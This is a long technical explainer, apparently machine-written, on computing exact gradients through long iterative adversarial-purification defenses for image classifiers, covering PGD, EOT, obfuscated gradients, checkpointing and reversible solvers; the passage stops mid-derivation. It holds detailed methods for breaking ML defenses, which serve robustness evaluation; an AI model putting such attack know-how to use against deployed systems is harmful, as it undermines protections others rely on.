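# Exact gradients through long iterative defenses: checkpointing, reversible computation and the robustness claims they tested

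## What must an attacker differentiate, and why does memory run out?

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually by too little for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. One family of defenses, called adversarial purification, uses a generative model to try to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. The model has learned what ordinary images look like, and it makes the input more like them, often over tens, hundreds or even thousands of small steps.

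Researchers test such a defense by attacking it. The standard attacks compute a gradient, which measures how the classifier's error responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and use it to alter the image. For a purified classifier, this means differentiating through the classifier and every cleaning step before it. Ordinary software stores each step's intermediate results on the graphics processor (GPU), and a long defense produces more than the GPU's memory can hold. Many published tests therefore used approximate gradients, which can make a defense look more robust than it is. Methods exist for computing the exact gradient in little memory, and several groups have used them to rerun the old tests.

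### The attack and its score

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an image that lies within a small distance of the original and that the classifier labels wrongly. The most common distance measure, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single colour value. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most eight levels.

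In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole defense, including its weights, and can differentiate through it. The attacker knows only the distribution of the random numbers the defense will draw when it runs, not their values.

The workhorse is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Write a(k) for the attacked image after k rounds, y for its true label, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the defended classifier loses confidence in y. Each round computes

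a(k+1) = Π[ a(k) + η · sign(∇L(a(k), y)) ]

The sign moves every colour value by a fixed amount η in whichever direction raises the loss, and Π pushes the result back inside the distance limit and the valid range of colours. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), PGD has become the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defenses. Because only the sign of each gradient entry matters, the attack still works if the gradient's overall scale is wrong, but many wrong signs can weaken it.

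Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the defense still classifies correctly after the attack. It depends on the attack as much as on the defense, and it can only overstate the defense's strength, because a better attack might have broken more of the images. Athalye et al. point out that one working attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

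Purification usually involves random noise, so the gradient differs between runs, and a step that fools the defense under one draw may fail under another. Attackers address this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) devised for physical objects in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They wanted a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier would mistake for a rifle from many angles, so at every attack step they sampled new viewpoints and averaged the gradients. It worked in 82 of 100 photographs. Against a defense that draws random noise, the attacker runs the defense several times per attack step, commonly 20, differentiates each run and averages the results. This is valid because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients.

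### The defense as a chain of steps

A good running example is DiffPure, the defense that Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise, a little at a time. DiffPure first adds noise to the incoming image a in a single jump,

x(0) = √c · a + √(1−c) · ε

where ε is random noise and c, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much of the image survives. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and of attacked images can only draw closer together as the noise grows, which is why noise washes out an attack. Too much of it washes out the cat or the ship as well. On a scale where 0 is the untouched image and 1 is pure noise, they went to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet for their main results.

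Then comes the denoising. At each step a large network estimates the noise in the current image, and the step subtracts a scaled part of that estimate and usually adds a little fresh noise. About a hundred such steps lead to a purified image, which goes to an ordinary classifier. Any defense of this kind has the form

x(t+1) = D(x(t), z(t)),  for t = 0, 1, …, T−1

followed by the classifier f applied to x(T). Here x(t) is the state, an array the size of the image, z(t) is the random noise of that step, and D is one denoising step, network included. (D also depends on the step number, which the notation leaves out. Papers on diffusion tend to count the steps in the other direction.)

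Diffusion is not the only case. Some purifiers use an energy-based model, a network U that assigns low values to images resembling its training data, and run Langevin dynamics on it:

x(t+1) = x(t) − (η²/2) · ∇U(x(t)) + η · z(t)

with η now the step size of the defense. Each step goes a little way downhill on U and adds noise. The best-known defense of this type takes 1,500 of these steps. Its step already contains a gradient, so an attacker who differentiates the chain has to differentiate a derivative.

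### Why the gradient needs every step at once

The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the first state as a product:

∂L/∂x(0) = ∂L/∂x(T) · J(T−1) · J(T−2) · … · J(1) · J(0)

J(t) is the Jacobian of step t, a table of how each number in the step's output responds to each number in its input. Multiplying the result by √c carries the gradient back through the noise jump to the attacked image. The formula holds for one draw of the noises z(t). The exact gradient is the derivative of the steps as the computer ran them for that draw, up to floating-point error.

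Nobody computes the tables in full. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so one Jacobian has over nine million entries. For a 256 by 256 colour image it has about 39 billion, which would take up about 155 GB. Reverse-mode differentiation, the method used to train neural networks, avoids this by starting from the left end of the product, where the first factor is a single row of numbers. Multiplying a row by a Jacobian gives another row, which software can compute layer by layer without building the Jacobian, using roughly as much computation as running the step. One backward sweep through the chain then gives the derivative for every pixel.

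The backward sweep needs the values from the forward run. For example, a toy defense that squares its input three times turns 3 into 9, then 81, then 6,561. The derivative of squaring is twice the input, so the derivative of the whole chain is (2·81) · (2·9) · (2·3) = 17,496. The sweep uses 81 first, then 9, then 3, so the earliest value has to stay available until the end.

A real denoising step is a deep network, so differentiating it also requires the activations inside the step, which are the outputs of the network's layers. Together these form the step graph. By default, automatic differentiation keeps each step graph until the backward sweep has passed that step. If one step graph takes G bytes and the defense has T steps, plain differentiation needs T × G bytes, plus memory for the networks' weights.

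Multiplying from the right end of the product instead would let the software discard each step's activations as soon as the step had run. But it would then have to track the effect of each input number separately, which takes 3,072 sweeps for a CIFAR-10 image rather than one. That is impractical when an attack uses twenty noise draws and a hundred rounds per image.

T times G becomes large after only a few steps. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) wanted to add noise to photographs to stop image generators from learning a person's face. Purification removes such noise, so, like an attacker, they had reason to differentiate through a purifier. Their denoiser, a 2 GB model for images of 256 by 256 pixels, needed up to 25 GB for five consecutive denoising steps. If the 2 GB are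 the weights, each step takes between 4 and 5 GB, and a hundred steps would need over 400 GB.

The Langevin defense uses a much smaller network but takes more steps, so it also runs out of memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, attacked a single CIFAR-10 image defended by 1,500 Langevin steps. With PyTorch's standard backpropagation, memory use grew linearly with the number of steps and exceeded the GPU's 16 GB after 150 steps. That suggests roughly a tenth of a gigabyte per step and about 160 GB for the full chain, for one image and one draw of the noise.

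EOT increases either memory use or running time, and the attacker can choose which. Processing twenty draws together takes twenty times the memory, and processing them one after another takes twenty times as long. With the settings Du and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 (100 attack rounds, 20 draws, 100 denoising steps), attacking one image takes 200,000 passes through the denoiser, not counting backward work. For the Langevin defense, the figure is three million steps. An evaluator can deal with slow attacks by waiting or testing fewer images (Nie and colleagues used 512 and Du and colleagues 510), but running out of memory stops the computation.

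The states take far less memory than the step graphs. One 256 by 256 colour image takes less than a megabyte and a hundred take about 80 MB, while the graph of a single step takes several gigabytes. Gradient checkpointing therefore stores the states and recomputes each step's graph when the backward sweep needs it.

### How a poor gradient flatters a defense

Before exact gradients became practical, evaluators worked around the memory limit. Nie and colleagues noted that evaluators of earlier purification defenses had the same memory problem and either used only black-box attacks, which don't need the defense's gradients, or replaced the full gradient with an approximation. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes a gradient by solving a second differential equation backward in time.

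High robust accuracy can mean that the defense is robust or that the attack failed, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. If the gradient points the wrong way, PGD moves around within the perturbation limit, the loss hardly rises, and most images keep their correct labels.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that the way the defense is built deprives an attacker of a useful gradient, whether or not its designers intended this. Obfuscated gradients take three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because a step rounds its input and so has no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients vary with the defense's random draws, so a single sample misleads the attacker. Vanishing or exploding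 gradients come from very deep computations, which the paper says often arise in defenses that repeatedly feed a network's output back in as its next input. Textbooks such as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) now also describe an unrolled defense as behaving like an extremely deep network.

With attacks built for each form, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially. One of the broken defenses, PixelDefend, is a direct predecessor of diffusion purification. It used a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one nearby before classifying it, and its designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031 (8/255). They had set aside attacks through the unrolled defense, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. Athalye and colleagues avoided unrolling by running the real defense forward and replacing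 its derivative with a simple approximation, a technique they named BPDA. Accuracy fell to 9%.

A second defense randomly resized and padded its input. Its designers likewise dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible", but EOT reduced the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

The attacks did not break every defense. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same limit, and the new attacks gave no reason to lower the robustness its designers had claimed. The paper also says evaluators should be suspicious when one-step attacks beat iterative ones or black-box attacks beat white-box ones. An attack with no distance limit should reach 100% success, and if it doesn't, the attack is at fault. These checks are useful and take little effort, though Athalye and colleagues warn that they may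 not catch every case.

They saw no sense in artificially limiting the attacker's computing power. If attacks succeed equally often against two defenses, but take ten seconds on one and one second on the other, the one that takes longer to attack is no more robust. The same argument applies to memory. A purifier that is hard to attack because 400 GB won't fit on a GPU is no more robust for it, and its protection lasts only until someone finds a way to compute the same gradient with less memory.

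The PixelDefend paper cited both memory limits and vanishing gradients as obstacles to an attacker. Memory is a limit of the evaluator's equipment, while a vanishing gradient is a property of the defense and stays just as small when computed exactly. An exact gradient can therefore still guide an attack badly, and an approximate one can work better. Du and colleagues argue that, for modern purifiers, approximate gradients can send the attack in the wrong direction and make a defense look less vulnerable than it is. The 2018 results can't settle this disagreement, because an approximate gradient worked against PixelDefend but nobody in that exchange had attacked it with the exact one.

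## How does recomputation give the exact gradient in little memory?

Recomputing a denoising step's graph works because running the step again from the same input state with the same noise produces the same activations.

### One step graph at a time

For one attacked image and one draw of the noise, the algorithm goes like this:

1. Run the defense forward with automatic differentiation switched off, saving each state x(t) and each noise array z(t) along the way.
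2. Switch differentiation on, feed the purified image x(T) to the classifier, and compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to x(T). This is an array the size of the image.
3. Go through the steps from the last to the first. At step t, load x(t) and z(t), run D(x(t), z(t)) once more to build its step graph, replace g with g · J(t), and delete the graph.
4. For a defense like DiffPure, multiply g by √c to account for the initial noise jump.

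The GPU never holds more than one step graph. To get g · J(t) in step 3, the software multiplies g by the output of D(x(t), z(t)) entry by entry, sums the products, and differentiates the sum with respect to x(t) while treating g as a constant. This takes one ordinary backward pass through one step.

In the toy defense that squares its input three times, the forward run saves 3, 9 and 81, the inputs to the three squarings. The loss is the output itself, so g starts at 1. The sweep loads 81 and differentiates 1 · x² at that value, which gives 162. It then loads 9 and differentiates 162 · x², which gives 2,916. Last, it loads 3 and differentiates 2,916 · x², which gives 17,496, the same answer as before.

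Recomputation must give the same gradient as plain backpropagation, which also works from the last step to the first. At step t, plain backpropagation needs only g and the activations inside that step. Those activations depend on x(t), z(t) and the network's weights, none of which change between the forward run and the backward sweep, so recomputing them gives the same values as storing them. The argument involves no approximation and holds for a chain of any length. In practice the two gradients can differ by rounding, and by much more if the code reruns a step under slightly different conditions.

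Du and colleagues compared the checkpointed gradients from MEFA, their attack framework, with those from plain backpropagation. On unattacked images, the two differed by between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, which is about the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic for numbers near one. This comparison is possible only when plain backpropagation fits in memory, which for their Langevin defense means up to about 150 steps.

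In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) checked the recomputation over the full length of the defense. When the backward sweep reruns a step, the output should equal the next state that the forward run saved, and they found an exact match at every step.

Checkpointing was used to train deep networks before it was used in these attacks. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, say they were the first to use it against diffusion purification. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, used it to attack a diffusion model that removes background noise from speech, trying to make the cleaned recording contain different words. In each of 25 steps, they checkpointed only the calls to the denoising network and left the simple arithmetic around those calls in an ordinary computation graph, which made memory use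 almost independent of the number of steps.

### What the saved states cost

Let s be the number of bytes in a state and G the number in a step graph. The software doesn't have to save every state. It can save every k-th one, and the backward sweep then reloads the start of a segment, reruns its k steps and holds all k of their graphs at once. Peak memory is

M(k) = (T/k) · s + k · G

With k = T there is a single segment, and the formula gives plain backpropagation's T × G bytes plus one state. Shorter segments mean more saved states and fewer graphs in memory together. The derivative of M with respect to k is −Ts/k² + G, and setting it to zero gives the best segment length:

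k = √(Ts/G)

If all T states together take less memory than one step graph, this number is below one. A segment can't be shorter than one step, so memory use is lowest when the software saves every state, which takes Ts + G. Segments of two steps use less memory only when the states together take more than two step graphs.

Purifiers are far from that point. A CIFAR-10 state has 3,072 four-byte numbers, or 12,288 bytes, so the states from 1,500 Langevin steps take 18 MB. The graph for one step of that defense takes about 0.1 GB. The formula gives a best k of about 0.4, and two-step segments would save memory only if the chain had more than about 16,000 steps. Saving every state brings the total to about 0.12 GB, compared with roughly 160 GB for plain backpropagation. The balance is similar for 256 by 256 pixel images.

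Saving the noise as well doubles the storage to 37 MB per draw, or about 737 MB for 20 EOT draws. An attack that averages the losses of the separate draws can finish one draw before starting the next and reuse the same 37 MB. MEFA instead averages the classifier's outputs before taking the loss, so all 20 forward runs have to finish before the first backward sweep begins. Either amount is small and can be kept off the GPU, as MEFA does by moving its saved states and noise to the computer's main memory.

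Du and colleagues give MEFA's memory use as O(1), or constant, in the number of steps T. This is true of the step graphs, but the memory for saved states still grows in proportion to T. Those states are kept outside GPU memory, which is why the measured GPU memory stayed flat up to 1,500 steps.

Kang and colleagues also claim O(1) memory, but say this ignores the saved samples. With a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, they measured almost constant memory use up to 1,000 steps, while the method that kept the whole graph could not reach 30. Their algorithm also saves the states of the noising phase, so at 1,000 steps it was storing about 400 MB in total. Kassis and colleagues describe memory use most accurately, as growing linearly with the number of steps but by a negligible amount per step.

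Once the chain's length no longer limits memory, the number of draws processed together determines whether an attack fits on the GPU. On a 40 GB GPU, Kassis and colleagues could fit at most 128 draws for a CIFAR-10 image and 8 for an ImageNet image, so one draw needs at most about 0.3 GB and 5 GB, respectively. The ImageNet figure is close to the 4 to 5 GB per step implied by the memory use that Yang and colleagues reported for images of that size.

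### Schedules that save fewer states

*Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2016) addresses a different problem, training networks with very many layers. There the state at a segment boundary is a layer's output, which is about as large as whatever the layer itself has to keep, so s equals G. With n layers, the formula becomes (n/k + k) · G. Its minimum is 2√n · G, at k = √n. A network of 1,000 layers would use segments of about 32 layers and hold about 63 units of G instead of 1,000. Each layer runs one extra time, which adds one forward pass. On a 1,000-layer network for ImageNet, the method reduced memory from 48 GB to 7 GB.

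It is better to save every state of a purifier than to apply the square-root rule to its steps. For 1,500 Langevin steps, the rule gives segments of 39 steps, whose graphs take about 4 GB, more than thirty times what the software needs when it saves every state. The rule is no faster either, because both methods rerun each step once.

Chen and colleagues also show that memory can shrink to the order of log n if the software does on the order of n log n extra forward work. Repeated halving is a simple example. The software saves the state in the middle of the chain, reverses the second half, then returns to the beginning and reverses the first half, splitting each half again in the same way. A chain of 1,024 steps then needs about ten saved states at a time, but the software runs about 5,000 extra steps.

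The binomial schedule of Andreas Griewank and Andrea Walther gets the most out of a fixed number of saved states. Suppose there is room for c states, counting the first, and no step may run more than r times without a graph. (Each step also runs once with a graph, when its turn comes.) Let N(c, r) be the longest chain the software can reverse under these limits. It runs forward some distance and saves a state there. The part of the chain after that point has c−1 places left and can be up to N(c−1, r) steps long. Once the software has reversed that part, the places are free again, so the part before the saved state has all c of them. But each of its steps has already run once, so it can be at most N(c, r−1) steps long. Therefore

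N(c, r) = N(c−1, r) + N(c, r−1)

This rule builds Pascal's triangle, and its solution is N(c, r) = (c+r)! / (c! · r!). With ten saved states and three sweeps, that comes to 13! / (10! · 3!) = 286 steps.

The binomial schedule runs a step 780 times without a graph and 286 times with one. Saving every state takes 286 runs of each kind, so the binomial schedule needs nearly twice as much forward computation. It would use 3.4 MB less memory for a CIFAR-10 image.

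Such schedules are worthwhile when a state is about as big as the graph of the step that produced it, or when a chain is so long that even main memory can't hold the states. An evaluator of purifiers is more likely to need them inside a step. If one step's graph doesn't fit on the GPU, no choice of k will help, because every segment contains at least one step. The remedy is to divide the layers of the denoising network into segments, as Chen and colleagues did, and run the network forward once more.

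### When the rerun needs the same noise

For most purifiers, the gradient doesn't need the noise that MEFA stores. A diffusion step and a Langevin step both add their noise at the end:

D(x, z) = m(x) + σ · z

where m is everything the step computes from its input and σ is a fixed number. The Jacobian is the derivative with respect to x, and the term σ · z doesn't contain x. So if the software has saved every state, it can rerun step t with any noise, or with none, and still get the right J(t). The rerun will produce the wrong next state, but that doesn't matter. The sweep uses the rerun only for its graph and loads the state it needs next from storage. The algorithm that Kang and colleagues published takes the saved samples as input and no noise at all.

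A segment longer than one step, however, has to replay its noise. Consider another toy defense, in which each step squares its input and adds noise. Starting from 3 with noises 1 and −2, the states are 3, then 10, then 98, and the derivative is (2·10) · (2·3) = 120. If the software saved both 3 and 10, it gets 120 whatever noise it uses in the rerun. If it saved only the 3 and the rerun draws a noise of 0, the second step starts from 9 and the result is (2·9) · (2·3) = 108. In a real purifier, a rerun with new noise would follow a different path, and the software would multiply the classifier's gradient for one purified image by Jacobians from the path to a different image.

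Some defenses need the noise replayed even when every state is saved. Guided purifiers nudge each denoising step towards the incoming image so that the cleaned picture keeps its content, and Kassis and colleagues point out that this guidance often uses its own random noise. That noise is inside m, and the Jacobian depends on it. They store a random seed, from which the software can regenerate every noise array on demand. Storing the arrays themselves would take T × s bytes whatever the value of k, so using a seed also saves memory and makes the segment formula above hold as written. Their correctness check needs the replay too, because a rerun with different noise can't reproduce the saved state.

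Replaying noise within one gradient computation doesn't make the defense less random, because the next draw and the next round of the attack both use fresh noise. Freezing the noise for a whole attack is a separate choice. Makarov and colleagues ran their speech attack both with fresh noise at every step and with a single frozen noise path, to isolate how much the randomness protected the system. An attack on the frozen version targets one run of the defense, which a real user would almost never get.

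### When the loss is a sum

So far the gradient has reached the image only through the chain of states. In a guided purifier, the incoming image a also enters every step directly, so the step is D(x(t), z(t), a) and the gradient has T additional routes. At each step, the sweep differentiates with respect to a as well as x(t) and adds the result for a to a second running total. At the end, it adds the two totals. The extra memory is one array the size of the image.

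Attacks can also attach loss terms to the intermediate states. Kang and colleagues use a term that rewards the attacker for pushing the state at a given noise level away from the noised image at that level. They wanted a signal that doesn't have to travel through the whole chain, where it might vanish. The backward sweep can handle such a term by adding its gradient to g when it reaches that state.

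Diffusion classifiers have no chain at all. They use the diffusion model itself to classify, by adding noise to the image at many levels and measuring how well the network estimates that noise when told to assume a particular class. For class y, the total error is

E(y) = Σ w(j) · ‖ε(j) − ε̂(a(j), j, y)‖²

where j runs over the noise levels, a(j) is the image with noise ε(j) mixed in, ε̂ is the network's estimate and w(j) is a weight. The predicted label is the class with the smallest error.

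None of these terms feeds into another, so the software can compute one, differentiate it immediately, add the gradient to a running total and delete the graph. This method, called gradient accumulation, needs the memory of one network pass and no saved states. If the attacker's loss is the error of the true class minus the error of a rival class, it needs no recomputation either.

The usual cross-entropy loss is a little more complicated because it depends on all the class errors jointly. By the chain rule, its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the E(y), and the weights depend on the final totals. The software therefore has to compute all the totals first, without graphs, and then go through the terms again with graphs and the right weights. This is also checkpointing, and it adds one forward pass. Here the second pass must use the same ε(j) as the first, because the noise goes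 into the network and affects the derivative.

EOT works the same way when the draws don't fit on the GPU together. In one of their attacks, Kassis and colleagues run as many purified copies as fit, add up the gradients over several such batches, and then update the image.

### What it costs in time

Checkpointing that saves every state runs each step twice, first without a graph and then with one. If a backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass, a checkpointed gradient takes three units of time, compared with two for plain backpropagation.

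The measurements are a little worse than that. On the Langevin defense, Du and colleagues found that checkpointing doubled the time for the same number of steps, and Makarov and colleagues also reported about twice the computation. Kang and colleagues, however, reported a runtime comparable to that of storing the whole graph.

Kassis and colleagues timed checkpointed gradients and runs of the defense alone on a 40 GB A100 GPU. An attack round here means one complete gradient, and the last column divides the round's time by the number of draws.

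| Images | Draws processed together | Purification only | One attack round | Per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 5.3 s | 17 s | 17 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6.5 s | 17 s | 1.7 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 26.5 s | 53 s | 0.4 s |
| ImageNet | 1 | 7 s | 16 s | 16 s |
| ImageNet | 8 | 25 s | 75 s | 9.4 s |

Computing a gradient takes two to three times as long as a purification, which roughly matches the number of passes. Running time can depend much more on whether the draws are processed together. Kassis and colleagues found that standard attack benchmarks purified the draws one at a time, and they calculate that processing 128 at once is up to 41 times faster on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where the networks are larger, batching gives less than a twofold speedup.

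Du and colleagues timed three ways of attacking the same diffusion defense on CIFAR-10, on the same hardware. MEFA took 18 minutes per image. The adjoint method, which evaluators adopted to save memory and which approximates the gradient, took 23 minutes, though they say larger batches would speed it up slightly. The surrogate process, which differentiates a shorter version of the defense with larger steps, took about 4 minutes.

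Du and colleagues used four machines with three 12 GB GPUs each, and a CIFAR-10 experiment took 4.5 days for the Langevin defense and 9 days for the diffusion defense. The Langevin chain is fifteen times as long, but its network is much smaller. They report 13 minutes per image for the Langevin defense, or 4.6 days for 510 images, which suggests that they processed the images roughly one at a time. They save the attacked images, so they can test one again in 27 seconds, with however many purifications they like.

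Attacks on ImageNet take even longer. Kassis and colleagues attacked 256 images with 16 draws per round, in two batches of eight, for up to 100 rounds. At 75 seconds a batch, running all 100 rounds on one image takes a little over four hours, so 256 images would take 44 days on one GPU. The real total was lower because the attack ends for each image as soon as it succeeds.

Kassis and colleagues don't think the surrogate's speed helps attackers much. Purification is too slow for anyone to craft adversarial images in real time, so an attacker will prepare them in advance and can wait. Speed matters more to an evaluator, because at the speeds Du and colleagues measured, processing 510 images on one GPU takes a day and a half with the surrogate and more than six days with the exact gradient.

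## Can the defense's steps be run backward instead of stored?

The backward sweep needs the input of every step, which checkpointing gets from storage. If the software can instead compute x(t) from x(t+1), as in reversible computation, it only has to keep the last state and can recover the others one by one as the sweep moves back through the chain.

Not every step can be run backward. In the toy defense, squaring turns both 3 and −3 into 9, so the input can't be recovered from the output alone. A step can be reversed only if different inputs always give different outputs and it is practical to compute the input from the output.

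### Steps built to run both ways

Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, built an image classifier out of steps with this property. Each block splits its input into two halves, x1 and x2, and computes

y1 = x1 + F(x2)
y2 = x2 + G(y1)

F and G are small networks here (G is no longer the size of a step graph). This arrangement is known as additive coupling, and subtraction reverses it:

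x2 = y2 − G(y1)
x1 = y1 − F(x2)

Neither F nor G needs an inverse, because the software only runs them forward, on values it already has. Suppose both square their input, and take x1 = 2 and x2 = 3. Then y1 = 2 + 3² = 11 and y2 = 3 + 11² = 124. To reverse the step, the software computes x2 = 124 − 11² = 3, then x1 = 11 − 3² = 2.

The backward sweep computes the gradient using only y1 = 11, which is an output, and x2 = 3, which it has just recovered. If the loss is y2, its derivative with respect to y1 is 2 · 11 = 22. The derivative with respect to x1 is also 22, because x1 enters y1 by plain addition. The derivative with respect to x2 is 133, the sum of a direct contribution of 1 and a contribution through y1 of 22 · (2 · 3) = 132.

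The reversible network misclassified 23.10% of ImageNet test images, compared with 23.01% for an ordinary network of similar size, and four times as many images fitted on each GPU during training. If forward and backward passes take equally long, the method needs about 50% more time than plain backpropagation, the same overhead as checkpointing. A few layers can't be reversed because they discard information when they reduce the image's resolution, so the software has to store their inputs.

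### Reversible solvers

The steps of a diffusion purifier approximate a differential equation, which describes how the image would change if the steps were infinitely small. Let r(x) be the rate of change that the denoising network gives for image x, and let h be the step size. The simplest solver, Euler's method, takes x to x + h · r(x). Adding noise σ · z at every step gives the Euler–Maruyama method. The Langevin defense has the same form, with r = −∇U and h = η²/2.

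Other solvers approximate the same equation with different arithmetic, and a few of them are reversible. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2021), in *MALI*, used one called the asynchronous leapfrog method to train neural ODEs, which are networks that replace a stack of layers with the solution of a differential equation. The solver carries a second array v, an estimate of the rate of change that starts out as r(x). One step computes

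k = x + (h/2) · v
v′ = 2r(k) − v
x′ = k + (h/2) · v′

Given x′ and v′, the inverse first recovers the midpoint k and then the rest:

k = x′ − (h/2) · v′
v = 2r(k) − v′
x = k − (h/2) · v

For example, let r(x) = −x, h = 0.2 and x = 1, so v = −1. The forward step gives k = 0.9, v′ = −1.8 + 1 = −0.8 and x′ = 0.9 − 0.08 = 0.82, close to the exact solution of about 0.819. The inverse gives k = 0.82 + 0.08 = 0.9, v = −1.8 + 0.8 = −1 and x = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The ordinary midpoint solver does nearly the same arithmetic but recomputes v from x at the start of each step. Reversing it would require r(x) before x is known, so it has no explicit inverse.

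The leapfrog method doesn't seem to extend to equations with noise, according to *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022). In *Efficient and Accurate Gradients for Neural SDEs*, Kidger, Foster and colleagues (2021) introduced the reversible Heun method, to their knowledge the first reversible solver for such equations. It also carries a second copy of the state. On a small test problem, its gradients matched those of the computed steps to floating-point error, while standard solvers run backward gave large errors. The noise must be the same in both directions, so the software has to store or regenerate it. For most purifiers, checkpointing that saves every state doesn't need the noise, but a reversed chain does because it must subtract the noise term σ · z to recover the previous state.

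McCallum and Foster (2024), in *Efficient, Accurate and Stable Gradients for Neural ODEs*, found a recipe that makes any solver reversible if it computes each step from the current state alone. Applied to Euler's method, it keeps two copies of the image, x and x̂, which start out equal:

x′ = λx + (1 − λ)x̂ + h · r(x̂)
x̂′ = x̂ + h · r(x′)

With λ = 1 this is additive coupling, with h · r in place of both F and G. Setting λ slightly below 1 makes the solver more stable. *Rex* (Blasingame and Liu, 2025) extended the method to diffusion models, with reversible versions of several popular samplers, both with and without noise. The samplers that use noise regenerate it from a single seed.

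### The defender chooses the sampler

In all of this work, whoever wants the gradient also chooses the solver. An attacker has to use the sampler the defender picked, usually DDPM (the standard noisy denoising step) or Euler–Maruyama, and neither has a closed-form inverse. The update x(t+1) = x(t) + h · r(x(t)) + σ · z(t) can't be rearranged to give x(t), because the unknown image appears both inside and outside the network.

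The attacker could swap in a reversible solver and differentiate that, but the result would be the exact gradient of a different process. With r(x) = −x and h = 0.2 again, starting from 1, two Euler steps give 0.8 and then 0.64. The reversible version with λ = 1 also gives 0.8 after one step, but its second copy is at 0.84, so the next step gives 0.8 − 0.168 = 0.632. The derivatives with respect to the starting value are also 0.64 and 0.632, so the substitute's gradient is about 1% too small. This error would not affect a PGD attack, which uses only the gradient's sign. With a real denoiser, the error depends on the network and the step size, and it can change the gradient's signs. Blasingame and Liu ran their reversible samplers and DDIM from the same random seeds and got different image-quality scores, so the two don't produce the same images.

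No published attack on a diffusion or Langevin purifier seems to have used a reversible solver. *ADBM* (2024) reviews how earlier evaluators computed gradients through DiffPure and lists the adjoint method, the surrogate process and checkpointing. Kang and colleagues and Du and colleagues both recompute from saved states. The closest work is in image generation. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) adjusts a generator's starting noise by gradient descent and saves memory with an invertible sampler, which it can do because people generating images can choose their sampler.

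One attack used a reversible solver, leapfrog, but its target was a classifier with no purifier. Zhuang and colleagues attacked their ImageNet neural ODE, which had about 70% accuracy on clean images, with a single gradient-sign step of 1/255. They computed the gradient with each of four solvers and ran the attacked classifier with each of the same four. When the classifier ran on Dopri5, a common adaptive solver, its accuracy fell to 15.71% with the leapfrog gradient and 15.15% with Dopri5's own. For any given classifier solver, changing the gradient's solver never moved accuracy by more than 0.6 points. This suggests that a mismatch between the two solvers can be harmless when every solver closely follows the same smooth equation. It is weak evidence about purifiers, because they take coarser, noisy steps and because a one-step attack makes much less use of its gradient than a hundred rounds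 of PGD.

### Inverting an ordinary step by iteration

An attacker who wants to reverse the defender's own steps can do it numerically. Suppose the software has saved the noise of an Euler–Maruyama step, or its seed. Subtracting the noise leaves w = x(t+1) − σ · z(t), and the unknown input x satisfies

x = w − h · r(x)

Start with the guess x₀ = w and repeat xᵢ₊₁ = w − h · r(xᵢ). Let K be the Lipschitz constant of r, the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. Subtracting the equation for the true x from the iteration gives

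‖xᵢ₊₁ − x‖ = h · ‖r(xᵢ) − r(x)‖ ≤ hK · ‖xᵢ − x‖

If q = hK is below 1, each round multiplies the error by q or less, so the guesses converge. The solution is also unique, because the distance between two different solutions would have to be at most q times itself, which is impossible. In the running example, reversing the step from 1 to 0.8 means iterating x = 0.8 + 0.2x. The guesses are 0.8, 0.96, 0.992 and 0.9984, with the error falling by a factor of five each time.

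*Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) uses this iteration to invert networks trained under a constraint that keeps q below 1. A defender's denoiser has no such constraint. A step with q of 1 or more may still have an inverse, but the attacker would have to find it by another method.

The iteration is also slow. Reducing an error by a factor of ten million, roughly the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, takes about 10 rounds at q = 0.2, 23 at q = 0.5 and 153 at q = 0.9. In *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025), 10 to 20 rounds gave small errors in most cases, but the experiments usually ran 50 to 100. Each round is a pass through the network, so inversion with ten rounds takes thirteen passes per step, counting the backward one, while checkpointing takes three.

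Small errors then accumulate along the chain. If two outputs of a step differ by some distance, their inputs can differ by up to 1/(1 − q) times as much, which follows from the same inequality. Let δ be the error that each inversion adds, and write A = 1/(1 − q). After T steps the total error can be as large as

δ · (A^T − 1) / (A − 1)

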